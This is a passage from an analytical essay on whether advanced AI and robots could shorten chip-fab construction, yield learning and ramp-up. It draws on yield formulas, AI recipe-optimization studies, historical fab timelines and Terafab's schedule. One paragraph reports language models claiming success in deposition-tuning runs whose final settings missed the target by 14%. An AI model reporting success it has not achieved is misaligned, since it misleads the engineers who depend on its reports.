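Coleman expects perfect maintenance robots to raise production by less than 1%, which seems plausible for a fab that already has enough good technicians. But the estimate is a poor guide to an industry trying to open many fabs at once. TSMC's first Arizona fab employs around 3,000 people, according to Tom's Hardware, though that includes managers that later fabs on the site won't need. At that rate, 20 new fabs would need 60,000 people, about 70% of TSMC's current workforce. Coleman cites forecasts that the industry will be short of 90,000 skilled technicians. He thinks better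 training would solve this, and it might at today's growth rates.

### What could robots do outside the fab?

Forethought's estimates treat robots as extra labor for the whole economy, including the construction and toolmaking that Coleman's figure leaves out. The takeoff modelers' argument therefore doesn't depend on robots being able to repair EUV machines.

A robot that worked 8,000 hours a year and got as much done per hour as a person could replace about four construction workers. Between 3,750 and 5,000 such robots could do a large fab's 30 to 40 million hours of construction work in a year. According to Tom's Hardware, 4,000 to 7,000 construction workers are on site at the peak of a project, so the robots wouldn't crowd the site any more than people do now. Concrete would still have to cure and some jobs would have to wait for others, so the project might take longer than a year.

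Robots would also need less proof of reliability for this work. If they got one pipe connection in 10,000 wrong, a fab with 100,000 connections would have ten bad ones. Contractors test the pipes before any wafers arrive, so they would find most of the leaks while leaks still cost little. Builders could therefore start using robots well before fab managers trusted them to work inside a vacuum chamber.

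Faster construction would make tool deliveries more important. Today a building takes so long that a chipmaker can order EUV machines after construction starts and still have them in time, if ASML has a slot. If robots finished the building in a year, even machines ordered on the first day would be late. With Coleman's 12 to 18 months for delivery and another three or four for setup, they would be ready after 15 to 22 months, which is three to ten months after the building.

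The chipmaker could avoid this wait by ordering before it started to build. ASML already saves some time by shipping machines early and doing part of the final testing at the customer's site. If there were no queue and the parts were in stock, assembly and setup would take only the seven to nine months that Coleman gives, and the machines would be ready before the building. But Zeiss, Trumpf and the other suppliers would first have to expand enough to have parts in stock. This seems to take a while even when demand is very strong, since ASML was already planning its 2028 capacity in July 2026. Once robots can build fabs quickly, they may therefore save more time by working in the suppliers' factories than by speeding up construction further.

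## Can better reasoning and simulation replace test runs on real wafers?

A fab with every machine in place can still produce mostly broken chips. Coleman doubts that even a very capable AI could skip the test runs, which have taken leading-edge fabs one to two years. A takeoff modeler could answer that an AI with good enough judgment and simulations would need far fewer test wafers than people do.

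### Why do AI chips need such a clean process?

If fatal defects land on a wafer at random, the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of the chip in square centimeters and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Large AI chips have an area of about 8 square centimeters, which is close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one piece.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may ruin five neighboring chips and miss all the others, so the simple formula underestimates the yield of large chips. Engineers often use the negative binomial model instead, *Y* = (1 + *AD*/*α*)^(−*α*), in which a smaller *α* means stronger clustering. The last column of the table uses *α* = 2.

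| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip if defects cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 51% |

Cutting defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a fab about 1.5 times as many working small chips from the same wafers. It gives almost 25 times as many working large chips, or nearly five times as many if defects cluster. A few good learning cycles could therefore add as much AI chip output as several new fabs.

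The gain is smaller in practice because chipmakers don't throw away every large chip with a defect. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing block, so the maker can disable the faulty ones and still sell the chip. Suppose only a quarter of an 8 cm² chip has to be free of defects, and spare blocks cover any defects in the other three quarters. The yield is then 37% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 82% at 0.1, so the cleaner process only slightly more than doubles output. A fab making such chips can start selling them well before its process is clean, and a buyer who badly needed chips might accept even lower yields.

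These formulas leave out errors that ruin the same spot on every chip, such as a badly tuned etch. Engineers usually have to fix these errors before random defects matter much.

### Why can't engineers find the problems on a computer?

Process steps affect each other. In Coleman's example, a change at step 50 causes defects at step 350. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* describes a similar problem on a smaller scale, in the light-sensitive film that EUV machines print on. The film's chemistry limits which settings work, and the uneven surface underneath limits which films work. The review therefore recommends working on both at the same time.

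Sensors also miss some causes of failure. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, warns that contamination or low yields can spread through several process steps before anyone notices. By then, the wafer's failure has many possible causes, and the engineer or AI may have no data on the real one.

Some faults are so rare that a small test will probably miss them. Suppose a fault affects one wafer in 1,000. A test lot of 25 wafers has only a 2.5% chance of including a faulty one, and a fab would have to run about 3,000 wafers for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. An AI wouldn't find the fault by studying 25 good wafers, however long it studied them, unless it already had some reason to suspect it.

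Coleman is less convincing when he says that quantum effects make the newest chips too unpredictable to simulate. He cites tunneling, in which electrons pass through a barrier too thin to stop them. Physicists can calculate how often this happens, and the programs engineers use to simulate transistors routinely include it. *AgenticTCAD* (2025) describes AI agents that write and run such simulations. It says the job is harder because companies keep most of their transistor research secret, which leaves few public examples to learn from.

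Quantum randomness matters in EUV lithography because so few photons hit each tiny spot that their number varies noticeably by chance, and some spots get too few. A simulation can't predict which spots will fail, but it can estimate how many will, which is often what a fab needs to know.

Ordinary chemistry is probably a bigger obstacle. Nearly half of the hundreds of steps in chipmaking use a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The result of a plasma step depends on an "inestimable number" of microscopic interactions between the wafer, the plasma and the parts of the machine, according to Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Engineers have to measure what the simulation can't calculate, but each experiment costs more than $1,000, so they typically test only about 100 of the trillions of possible combinations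 of settings. With so little data, a learned model tends to memorize the examples instead of finding the general pattern, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab*.

Simulations let engineers test far more combinations. Kanarik and colleagues at the toolmaker Lam Research tried 35,000 random recipes on a simulator of an etching step. At $1,000 each, the same tests on real wafers would have cost $35 million. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists many ways to combine physics-based simulation with AI, including a learned model that shortens circuit simulations. But an AI model trained to imitate a simulator also reproduces the simulator's mistakes. In a 2024 talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, Richard Gottscho described Lam's virtual etching tool as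 "not precisely predictive".

An imprecise model could still save many test runs. In Lam's virtual tool, a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. An expert couldn't have calculated the right recipe, but knew enough to narrow the range of each setting, which raised the chance to 0.27%, or 90 times as high.

### How much time would faster thinking save?

Suppose a fab needs *N* learning cycles, one after another. Each cycle takes *P* weeks to process the wafers and *R* weeks to analyze them and choose the next change, so the total is *N*(*P* + *R*) weeks. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume *P* = 14 and *R* = 2.

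| Case | Cycles | Weeks per cycle | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| Better choices at human speed | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Instant analysis and better choices | 3 | 14 | 42 |

Instant analysis saves only 12.5% of the time. An AI that thinks no faster than a person but chooses experiments well enough to halve the number of cycles saves 50%. So the number of cycles that better choices would save matters much more than how fast the AI thinks. Coleman defines AGI mainly by its speed, which may be one reason he expects it to make so little difference.

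A fab that copies an existing process, as TSMC's first Arizona fab did, should need fewer cycles than one that introduces a new generation of chips.

Fabs also have several ways to learn more per week, and an AI could use all of them.

A partial run sends wafers only through the steps needed to answer one question. If four of the six cycles could be partial runs of two weeks each, the total time, assuming instant analysis, would fall from 84 weeks to 36. Partial runs can't reveal a problem that only appears 300 steps later, so the fab still needs some full runs.

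Priority lots skip the queues in front of tools. If wafers spent four of the 14 weeks waiting, a priority lot could finish in ten. But every priority lot makes other lots wait longer, so a busy fab can run only a few. A new fab with no customer wafers yet can prioritize test wafers more easily, though it may not have all its tools.

Engineers can test many changes at once by running lots in parallel, and they can start new lots every week without waiting for earlier results. This works well for independent experiments, but if one experiment depends on the result of another, the fab still has to wait. Some tests also need many wafers because random variation in yield can hide a real improvement, as Bohn found.

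AI would make it much easier to plan and analyze thousands of experiments at once. Tests of single steps would be cheap compared with the fab itself. At $2,000 each, 10,000 tests would cost $20 million, or 0.1% of the price of a $20 billion fab. Running wafers through the whole process costs far more and takes up time on tools that the fab may need for production.

Measurements during processing can reveal a bad result early. If engineers discover in week three that an experiment has failed, they can start again 11 weeks sooner. But measuring wafers slows production, so fabs can't check everything. *Development of Virtual Metrology Using Plasma Information Variables* describes a way to predict the result of silicon etching from sensor readings in the tool, instead of measuring every wafer. These predictions depend on earlier measurements of similar wafers, so they are probably least reliable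 for a completely new process.

Combining these methods could save far more time than instant analysis. Two partial runs of two weeks each and two full runs of ten weeks each would take 24 weeks, a quarter of the original 96. Almost all of the remaining time would be physical processing. To cut it much further, engineers would need faster tools or enough trust in the AI to skip another full run.

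### What have experiments with AI found?

In the study by Kanarik and colleagues, engineers and algorithms competed in a game to find the best Recipe settings for a single plasma step that etches a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players tested each set of settings, or recipe, on a simulator that Lam had calibrated with existing data, rather than on real wafers. In the game, each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000.

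Three senior and three junior engineers took part, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms then made 100 attempts each. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The team let one of the other attempts run until it reached the target, which cost $739,000. The cheapest approach was for the best engineer to make the early progress and then hand over to an algorithm, which reduced the median cost to $52,000. Handing over earlier or later cost more.

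The algorithms started without any knowledge of physics or chemistry, so their failure is weak evidence about how AI models trained on textbooks would do. The game is better evidence that knowledge reduces the number of trials, because senior engineers needed only about half as much money as junior ones to make the same progress.

The game measured cost, but a cheaper search can take longer. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tested one. The winner needed 84 trials, according to *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025). At the game's prices, that means 21 batches. An algorithm that needed half as many recipes but tested them one at a time would need 42 batches, which would take twice as long if every batch takes the same time.

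Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, report finding a recipe for a similar etch in only five trials. They first train one AI model to imitate the etching tool, then train a second to work backward from the result they want to the settings that should produce it. They use the five trials to correct the second model.

The comparison between five trials and 84 is less impressive than it looks. The five trials don't include the data used to train the first model. The tool was also simulated, because real trials would have cost too much. The recipe used more than twice as much methane as the senior engineers in Lam's study were willing to consider. Someone would have to etch a real wafer to learn whether the AI found something the engineers missed or exploited an error in the simulation.

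Language models can also tune a simulated process without special training. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, optimize atomic layer deposition, which builds a film in extremely thin layers. The models had to find how long to expose the wafer to each of two gases. They reported success in 199 of 200 runs.

But the models sometimes stopped too early. In the hardest case, GPT-5 started with exposure times that were far too short, and its final settings gave average film growth 14% below the target. With a better starting point, it came within 1% after about eight trials. A fab couldn't rely on reports of success from these models, which are now well behind the best. The simulation was also just a few equations, much simpler than a real tool.

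*VPEvolve* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could learn from its own experiments. The agent had to set up software that adjusts the pattern on a mask, the template for printing a chip, to correct for the way light distorts small shapes. It could read process manuals, and after each trial it updated its notes on what worked and when. With ten software runs per case, its largest errors were smaller than those of seven other methods. Commercial software produced the scores, on a test based on a 45-nanometer design kit, which is many generations behind the leading edge.

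Planning a whole process is harder than tuning one step. According to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), language models can draft a sequence of process steps with "surprising fluency", but the drafts include steps that the fab's tools can't carry out. Some would also expose the wafer to too much heat or contaminate it. The paper recommends combining the language model with a program that checks its plans against rules that engineers have already written down. The program wouldn't catch an interaction that nobody knows about.

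### What happened on real machines?

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test on production wafers. Laser dicing cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. The algorithm had to choose 11 settings that would let the laser cut quickly without cracking the chips or leaving them too weak. A technician ran the machine and measured the results.

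The search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer would normally need two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved skilled labor but probably no time. Its best recipe was 8% faster than the engineer's. An engineer then improved that recipe, making it 34% faster than the one the engineer had developed alone.

The experiment also showed why predictions need checking. Without running new experiments, the team used the algorithm's model to choose a recipe that put speed first. The recipe was fast, but its rate of cracked corners on a real wafer was 16%, above the permitted 10%. The team tested each final recipe on only one new wafer, which is too few to find rare failures.

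In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent write instructions for a real deposition machine. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude models, had to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometers thick. It calculated each layer's deposition time from rates the lab had measured earlier.

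Before the experiment, the team calculated that these rates should produce the right thickness to within 0.5%. The first result on the real machine was off by 20%. After one round of measurement and correction by the agent, the error was 2.26%, and after a second it was 0.79%, well within the 3% limit the team had set in advance.

The team planned to make a mirror with a recipe written by a person but never did, so it is hard to tell whether the agent caused the first error. A change in the machine's control software might also have contributed. People helped the agent by entering the measurements and amending its instructions seven times. Three of the amendments added knowledge about the process that was missing from the lab's calibration records.

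Other labs have automated more of the physical work. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system that grows films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. A robotic arm moves each sample in and out of the chamber and an algorithm chooses the next settings, but a person still carries the sample to the measuring instrument. According to Penkov and colleagues, a person who followed rules drawn from such a system's data grew better films than the algorithm had. So better analysis of existing data seems to have helped even after the algorithm finished its search.

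None of these experiments sent wafers through hundreds of later steps, so none measured how many full runs AI could save. Success on one step may not carry over to a whole process. Suppose a new process has 500 steps and an AI has a 99% chance of getting each one right on the first try. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is less than 1%. At 99.9% per step, it is 61%. An AI would have to be extremely reliable before a fab could expect a new process to work the first time, though partial runs could catch many errors before a full run.

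The experiments make a reduction from six full cycles to three seem plausible. Much of early process development is tuning individual steps, where knowledge and a few measurements can replace many trials. The evidence for a reduction to one cycle is much weaker.

### How long do life tests take?

A chip that works when it leaves the fab may still fail within a year. Chipmakers therefore run samples at high temperature, and often at a higher voltage than normal, to age them faster. In a common test, they run 77 chips from each of three production lots at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If none of the 231 chips fails, the chipmaker can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of its chips would fail the same test.

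Engineers estimate how much normal use the test represents with the Arrhenius equation. The speed-up from heat is

e^((*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)),

where *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *E*, the activation energy, describes how strongly heat accelerates a particular kind of wear. With a typical value of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times as fast in the test, so six weeks represent almost nine years. A chip that normally runs at 85°C ages only about ten times as fast, and the same six weeks represent just over one year.

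This makes life tests less informative for AI chips that run hot. Testers can also raise the voltage if they know how it affects wear. As with tests of machine parts, overly harsh conditions could cause wear that wouldn't occur in normal use, so an AI couldn't shorten the test to a few hours just by raising the temperature.

The tests don't have to add six weeks to a fab's schedule, because engineers can keep improving yield while the tests run. But if the engineers change a material or an important step, they may have to repeat them. An AI that kept finding improvements would have to either decide when to stop changing the process or save up changes and test them together.

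Buyers could also install chips before the tests finished and accept that some might fail early. This would be reckless for chips that control a car's brakes, but less so for a data center that can replace broken chips and expects to retire the whole generation within a few years. So in a takeoff, life tests would probably delay AI chips by weeks, while the learning cycles before them could still take many months.

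## Have unusually fast projects beaten the normal timetable?

Fabs take longer to build than physics requires, because builders wait for permits, stop work at night and hold off on ordering expensive tools until they need them. An owner with enough money and urgency could avoid much of this delay today. If such delays account for most of the lead time, companies in an AI takeoff could build much faster even before robots learned any new skills. If they account for little of it, AI would have to speed up the physical work itself.

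### What do 635 past fabs show?

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 began production an average of 682 days, or about 1.9 years, after construction started.

| Region | Average days from construction to production | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 1.6 |
| South Korea | 620 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 1.8 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | 1.9 |
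| China | 701 | 1.9 |
| Americas | 736 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 2.1 |

The differences between regions are fairly small. If every region had matched Japan, the world average would have fallen by only 14%.

The average US project took 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642. Chipmakers in both places buy most of their tools from the same suppliers, so the physics of chipmaking can't explain why only the US became so much slower. At Taiwan's pace, US projects in the 2010s would have taken about 30% less time.

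VerWey thinks permits are part of the reason. But these figures start when construction does, so they leave out time spent getting permits beforehand. Permits could explain the difference only if they also delayed work after construction began. The gap is larger when the count starts earlier. Exyte puts the US figure at 38 months, including permits and design, while TechSpot reports that a very large fab in Taiwan, built for an American company, took about 20 months. Europe averages about 34.

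The comparison has other problems. It counts a small fab for simple chips the same as a huge one for advanced chips, and different countries build different kinds. Companies sometimes slow a project because demand has fallen. VerWey also leaves out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often choose over new sites. The figures are averages, so they don't show how fast the fastest projects were.

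China's 32 largest new fabs, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 655 days, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. So a very large project doesn't seem to need much more time than a small one if the builders can put enough people and equipment on it.

Roughly a third to a half of the time before a US fab produces its first wafers could therefore be slack. Builders in Taiwan and Japan have probably already removed much of the similar slack from their schedules, so extra money would save less time there. These estimates exclude the production ramp, and no region comes close to building fabs in months.

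### Kumamoto and Shanghai

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is a well-known fast project. TSMC began construction in April 2022, with crews working around the clock, and opened the plant in February 2024. Volume production started that December, 32 months after construction began. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 45 months to reach volume production.

Kumamoto shows that the same company can build much faster in one country than in another. But it makes much older kinds of chips than Arizona does, using processes that TSMC had already run for years and that don't need EUV machines. Even so, it took ten months to get from opening to volume production. Kumamoto also took longer than VerWey's average for Japan, probably because VerWey measures to the start of production rather than to volume production.

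Nenni quotes Wei as saying that TSMC's second fab in Japan will use the 3-nanometer process, with volume production in 2028. That project should make a better comparison with Arizona, because TSMC's second fab there uses the same generation of technology.

Tesla's Shanghai car factory, the fastest case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, took only ten months. It's good evidence that a determined company can put up a large building and fill it with machines in less than a year. It says much less about fabs, for several reasons:

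- Tesla was already making the same car in California, so it knew how to build it.
- A car plant doesn't need a cleanroom, or thousands of connections for ultrapure gases and chemicals.
- Many companies sell presses, welding robots and paint equipment, while only ASML sells EUV machines.
- Workers can assemble a car in days and fix many faults at the end. A wafer takes months, and a mistake in an early step usually can't be repaired.

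Suppose a builder as fast as Tesla put up a leading-edge fab's building in 10 months instead of 20. If installing tools and ramping up production still took 23 months, the whole project would take 33 months instead of 43, a 23% reduction. The tools would also have to arrive 10 months earlier.

Musk's AI company xAI built a data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, even faster. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, gives 122 days for the first part and another 92 days to double it to 200,000 AI chips. The figures come from the company's own website, and the article appeared on a trading site, so they warrant some caution. The builders started with an existing factory building. Most importantly, the chips arrived finished, and installing a working AI chip is much easier than installing the machines that make one.

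### Does concrete set a minimum?

Coleman's *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* lists concrete among the things that even AGI can't speed up. He allows a month for it to reach full strength, probably because concrete's strength is usually tested 28 days after pouring.

Builders start each level of a fab before the concrete below has cured for a full month. Waiting that long at each of five levels would add five months to the project. Ordinary concrete typically reaches about two thirds of its 28-day strength within a week, and crews can keep building upward if they leave supports under the new floor. They can also pay for mixes that harden in a day or two, or order beams and panels that a factory has already cast and cured. Work elsewhere on the site continues while the concrete cures.

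So builders can already avoid most of this delay. Curing would matter more if robots could finish the rest of the building in six months, since a one-month wait would then add a sixth to the schedule. Even then, curing wouldn't be a good reason to think a fab must take years.

### Terafab's timetable

Terafab is the most ambitious current attempt to beat the normal timetable for a leading-edge fab. SpaceX and Tesla are building it in Grimes County, Texas, to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site. Its planned size is 100 million square feet (Hong 2026), more than five times that of the world's largest building. Tesla is also building a smaller research fab near Austin, where engineers can develop the process before the main plant is ready.

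On a SpaceX call in October 2026, Musk said he hoped for a working test chip from Austin around May or June 2027 and volume production in Texas in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on these dates and called them "insanely fast", according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. He said only that volume production by then was "at least in the set of possible outcomes". This is more an aspiration than a forecast, and Musk has often missed his own dates.

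SemiAnalysis expects Terafab to take much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026) reports that the firm estimates 20 months to build the first phase in Grimes County, 17 months to equip it and six months to ramp up production. The fab would begin operating in late 2029 and reach volume production by mid-2030.

To compare these dates, we need a common start. Reports disagree about when construction began:

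- Drone footage from mid-September 2026 showed foundation digging and steel reinforcement, so Tom's Hardware infers that structural work had started by early September.
- Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counted the first phase as an October start, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).
- A Russian report from November 30, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), described new buildings rising on the site.
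- KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives December 1 as the start of the construction window, with the county still reviewing permits.

These reports could all be right if crews were allowed to start on foundations and smaller buildings before the county approved the main plant. The table counts from September 1, 2026. Counting from December instead would shorten Musk's schedule by three months.

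| Forecast or earlier project | Volume production | Months from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | July–December 2028 | 22–28 |
| At Kumamoto's pace | May 2029 | 32 |
| At the first Arizona fab's pace | Mid-2030 | 45 |
| SemiAnalysis | Mid-2030 | About 45 |
| Wei's rule, including the full ramp | September 2029–September 2031 | 36–60 |

SemiAnalysis therefore expects Terafab to take about as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, which is quite optimistic for companies that have never run a fab. SemiAnalysis's three stages add up to only 43 months, which implies its count starts a couple of months later than the table's.

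If the building takes 20 months, as SemiAnalysis expects, Musk's target would leave two to eight months to install the tools, qualify them and ramp up production, compared with the 23 months SemiAnalysis allows. To meet his dates, Musk would have to finish the building much sooner or install tools in one part of it while crews were still working on the rest.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as volume production. By Wei's rule, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, so one started in September 2026 would be built between September 2028 and September 2029. If Musk means only that the fab will have started producing useful chips by the end of 2028, his target is near the fast end of Wei's range. If he means that the fab will be running at its planned output by then, he would have to beat Wei's fastest case by at least eight months.

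The test chip, a simple memory called SRAM, will be an earlier check on the schedule. SemiAnalysis expects the Austin building to take 15 months from its April 2026 groundbreaking, and the tools another six. The fab would then begin processing wafers around January 2028, more than half a year after Musk's date for a working chip.

If the test chip takes three months to make, Tesla would have to start the wafers by about March 2027 to have a working chip in June, but its first EUV machine reportedly won't arrive until the middle of that year. Tesla might finish part of the cleanroom early and make a simpler chip that doesn't need EUV, but that would be a weaker test of whether it can run a leading-edge process.

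### Which shortcuts is Terafab taking?

Terafab's largest advantage is that it doesn't have to invent its own process, because it plans to use Intel's 14A, a future leading-edge process. Jon Peddie Research's *Tesla SpaceX bet big on Terafab* describes Intel as licensing the technology without running the fab. Intel has a good reason to help, since SemiAnalysis' *Intel should raise capital* treats Terafab as the large customer commitment that solves Intel's capacity problem for 14A.

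But Intel's 14A process isn't ready to copy. Intel plans to start high-volume production with it in the second half of 2028, when Musk also wants Terafab to reach volume. On SemiAnalysis's schedule, Terafab would follow at least a year and a half after Intel and could use settings that Intel had already proved. On Musk's schedule, a new company would reach volume at about the same time as the process's inventor, with less chance to learn from Intel's mistakes.

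Terafab has also hired people with experience running fabs. *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Terafab's director, Gary Jiang, spent nearly 18 years at Intel. He was a factory manager in Arizona, where he helped prepare Intel's fabs for 18A, the process before 14A. His experience is very relevant, but TSMC needed more than one experienced manager to move its know-how to Arizona.

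SpaceX reportedly ordered tools in April 2026, about four months before it announced the Grimes County site. Ordering early probably saves more time than any change in how crews pour concrete, because a fab can't run without its machines. Counting from the order instead of the announcement also makes the project seem about four months longer. From April 2026, Musk's target is 27 to 33 months away and SemiAnalysis's is about 51.

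The order for Terafab's first EUV machine may have been among them. If so, delivery in mid-2027 would take around 14 months, which is within the 12 to 18 months Coleman gives as normal. The machine may then sit unused for several months because the Austin building won't be ready. If it costs $300 million and loses its value evenly over five years, six idle months would cost $30 million, or about 0.2% of the first phase's $16.8 billion budget. A company in a hurry could easily accept that cost to keep the machine from delaying the rest of the fab.

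Musk has pressed other suppliers to hurry too. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab's buyers visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. On the October call, Musk thanked ASML and others for speeding up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). He didn't say how much time this had saved.

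If a supplier moves Terafab ahead of another customer, Terafab gets its fab sooner, the other customer waits longer, and the world's chip capacity hardly changes. So one fast project can't show how quickly the whole industry could grow. But suppliers can also respond by making more machines. ASML's finance chief told Reuters in July 2026 that the company's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 take Terafab's demand into account.

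ASML also wants to cut the time to build and test an EUV machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same assembly space could then produce about 38–47% more machines, if suppliers delivered enough parts. This is some of the best evidence that time can be saved outside construction, because assembly and testing looked like physical work that would always take about as long. Strong demand seems to have been enough to make ASML look for a faster process.

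Musk also hopes to use machines that no chipmaker uses today. He has praised free-electron lasers as a light source for lithography. These lasers make light by sending fast electrons past a series of magnets, and in principle they could ease the shortage of EUV machines. But Tom's Hardware points out that to use them, Terafab would have to change Intel's process, qualify the new equipment and perhaps use different masks and light-sensitive films. That would delay the first fab, which is probably why Terafab has ordered an ordinary EUV machine.

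Musk's two aims therefore conflict. Copying Intel is the quickest way to open one fab, but custom machines might eventually let companies open many more. For a takeoff, the custom machines would matter more. A light source that manufacturers could produce quickly and in large numbers would be close to one of the breakthroughs Coleman says would change his mind.

### How much weight does Wei's answer deserve?

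Wei gave his estimate of building and ramp times when asked about Terafab on TSMC's April 2026 earnings call, and said there were "no shortcuts". In June, he wished Musk "good luck" and told shareholders the project would take "quite long", according to Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* (2026).

Few people know more about building fabs than Wei, and his figure of three to five years fits the 45 months that TSMC's first Arizona fab took. But TSMC would lose some pricing power if customers could make their own chips. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026) suggests that TSMC might benefit from making Musk doubt his plan. Wei was also talking to investors, who would want to hear that a rival can't catch up quickly.

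TSMC has found a quicker way to add capacity than building from scratch. Culpium reports that the company has closed old 6-inch and 8-inch wafer lines to make room for leading-edge production. A newcomer like Terafab has no old lines to close. But Wei was talking about new fabs, so his timetable doesn't limit how fast chip production as a whole can grow.

More importantly, Wei was answering a question about Terafab, a competitor that will use human engineers, existing construction methods and tools from the usual suppliers. His answer is good evidence about Terafab and about how long fabs would take to build at the start of a takeoff. He wasn't asked how long a fab would take if millions of AI engineers and capable robots worked on it, so his answer doesn't address the takeoff models that people quote it against.

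### What would Terafab's success or failure show?

Terafab would be an unusual success even if it opened late. According to Tom's Hardware, the new contract chipmakers of recent decades were spun off from established companies, had government backing or made niche products. If a newcomer reached volume production of leading-edge chips by mid-2030, it would match the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab with far less experience. That would be evidence that money, a licensed process and good hires can replace much of a company's own experience.

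If Terafab reaches volume production by the end of 2028, it will have taken 38–51% less time than the first Arizona fab, and much of Arizona's timetable was probably slack. Takeoff modelers could then reasonably assume a construction and ramp time of around two years instead of nearly four. In the simple payback model, with plants that earn back their cost in a year, cutting the delay from four years to two shortens the doubling time from about 2.3 years to 1.6. But the industry would only get this benefit if other companies could build as fast at the same time.

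The fab would still take years rather than months to build. It would test organization and money rather than superhuman AI, since companies could already have done the same things ten years ago: license a process, hire Intel's managers and order tools early.

Musk could announce volume production when the fab is making only a few thousand wafers a month with poor yields. A better test of success would be 20,000 wafers a month with yields close to Intel's. Tom's Hardware gives that volume as typical for one phase of a leading-edge logic fab. Terafab's first phase may start smaller, since its $16.8 billion is less than a leading-edge fab usually costs. The long-term goal is 1 million wafers a month. The 300,000 logic wafers in that total would need about 15 phases of 20,000, and Terafab hasn't named a process for the 700,000 memory wafers.

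Failure would be harder to interpret. If Terafab had its building and tools on time but spent two years struggling with yield, that would support Coleman's view that fabs can't avoid slow test runs on real wafers. If finished cleanrooms stood empty because tools arrived late, the supply of tools would look like the more serious limit. But Terafab could also miss its dates because Intel was late with 14A, or because Musk ran short of money or changed his plans. Delays like these would be weak evidence about how quickly a more capable AI could build a fab.

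## How does the answer change with the capability of the AI?

Terafab can only test what people can do with money, hired experts and existing machines. Forecasts of AI-built fabs assume more capable builders, but the assumed capabilities vary, so two forecasts can differ enormously without contradicting each other.

### Three levels of AI

It helps to separate three levels:

- Desk AI does all the work that people do at a computer, ten times as fast.
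- Robot AI adds abundant robots as able as skilled workers. They can weld pipe, install tools and repair machines, but they use today's production technology.
- Inventor AI can also invent production technology far beyond today's, such as a replacement for EUV lithography.

The difference between desk AI and inventor AI is partly a matter of time, because much of research is desk work, and a desk AI could do 50 years of it in five. Whether that leads to a new way of making chips depends on how many slow experiments developing one would take. A forecast can reasonably ignore this possibility for the next two or three years, but not for the next 20.

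Coleman defines AGI as desk AI. His second case includes humanoid robots, but mainly as technicians in finished fabs, and he argues that training people would be much faster than making millions of robots. Forethought also expects robots to be scarce at first, with years between the first perfect humanoid robot and millions of them. Its doubling time of about a year applies once AI can run robots and factories without human labor. So Coleman mostly describes the first few years after desk AI arrives, while Forethought mostly describes a later economy that can build its own robots.

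They do disagree about desk AI. Forethought's tenfold gain from AI-directed human workers needs no advance in robotics. The workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can correct them in real time. Coleman starts from similar AI and expects chip capacity to grow only 20–30% faster than it would anyway. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tenfold gain happens once and covers all industry, but Forethought clearly expects much more from AI without robots.

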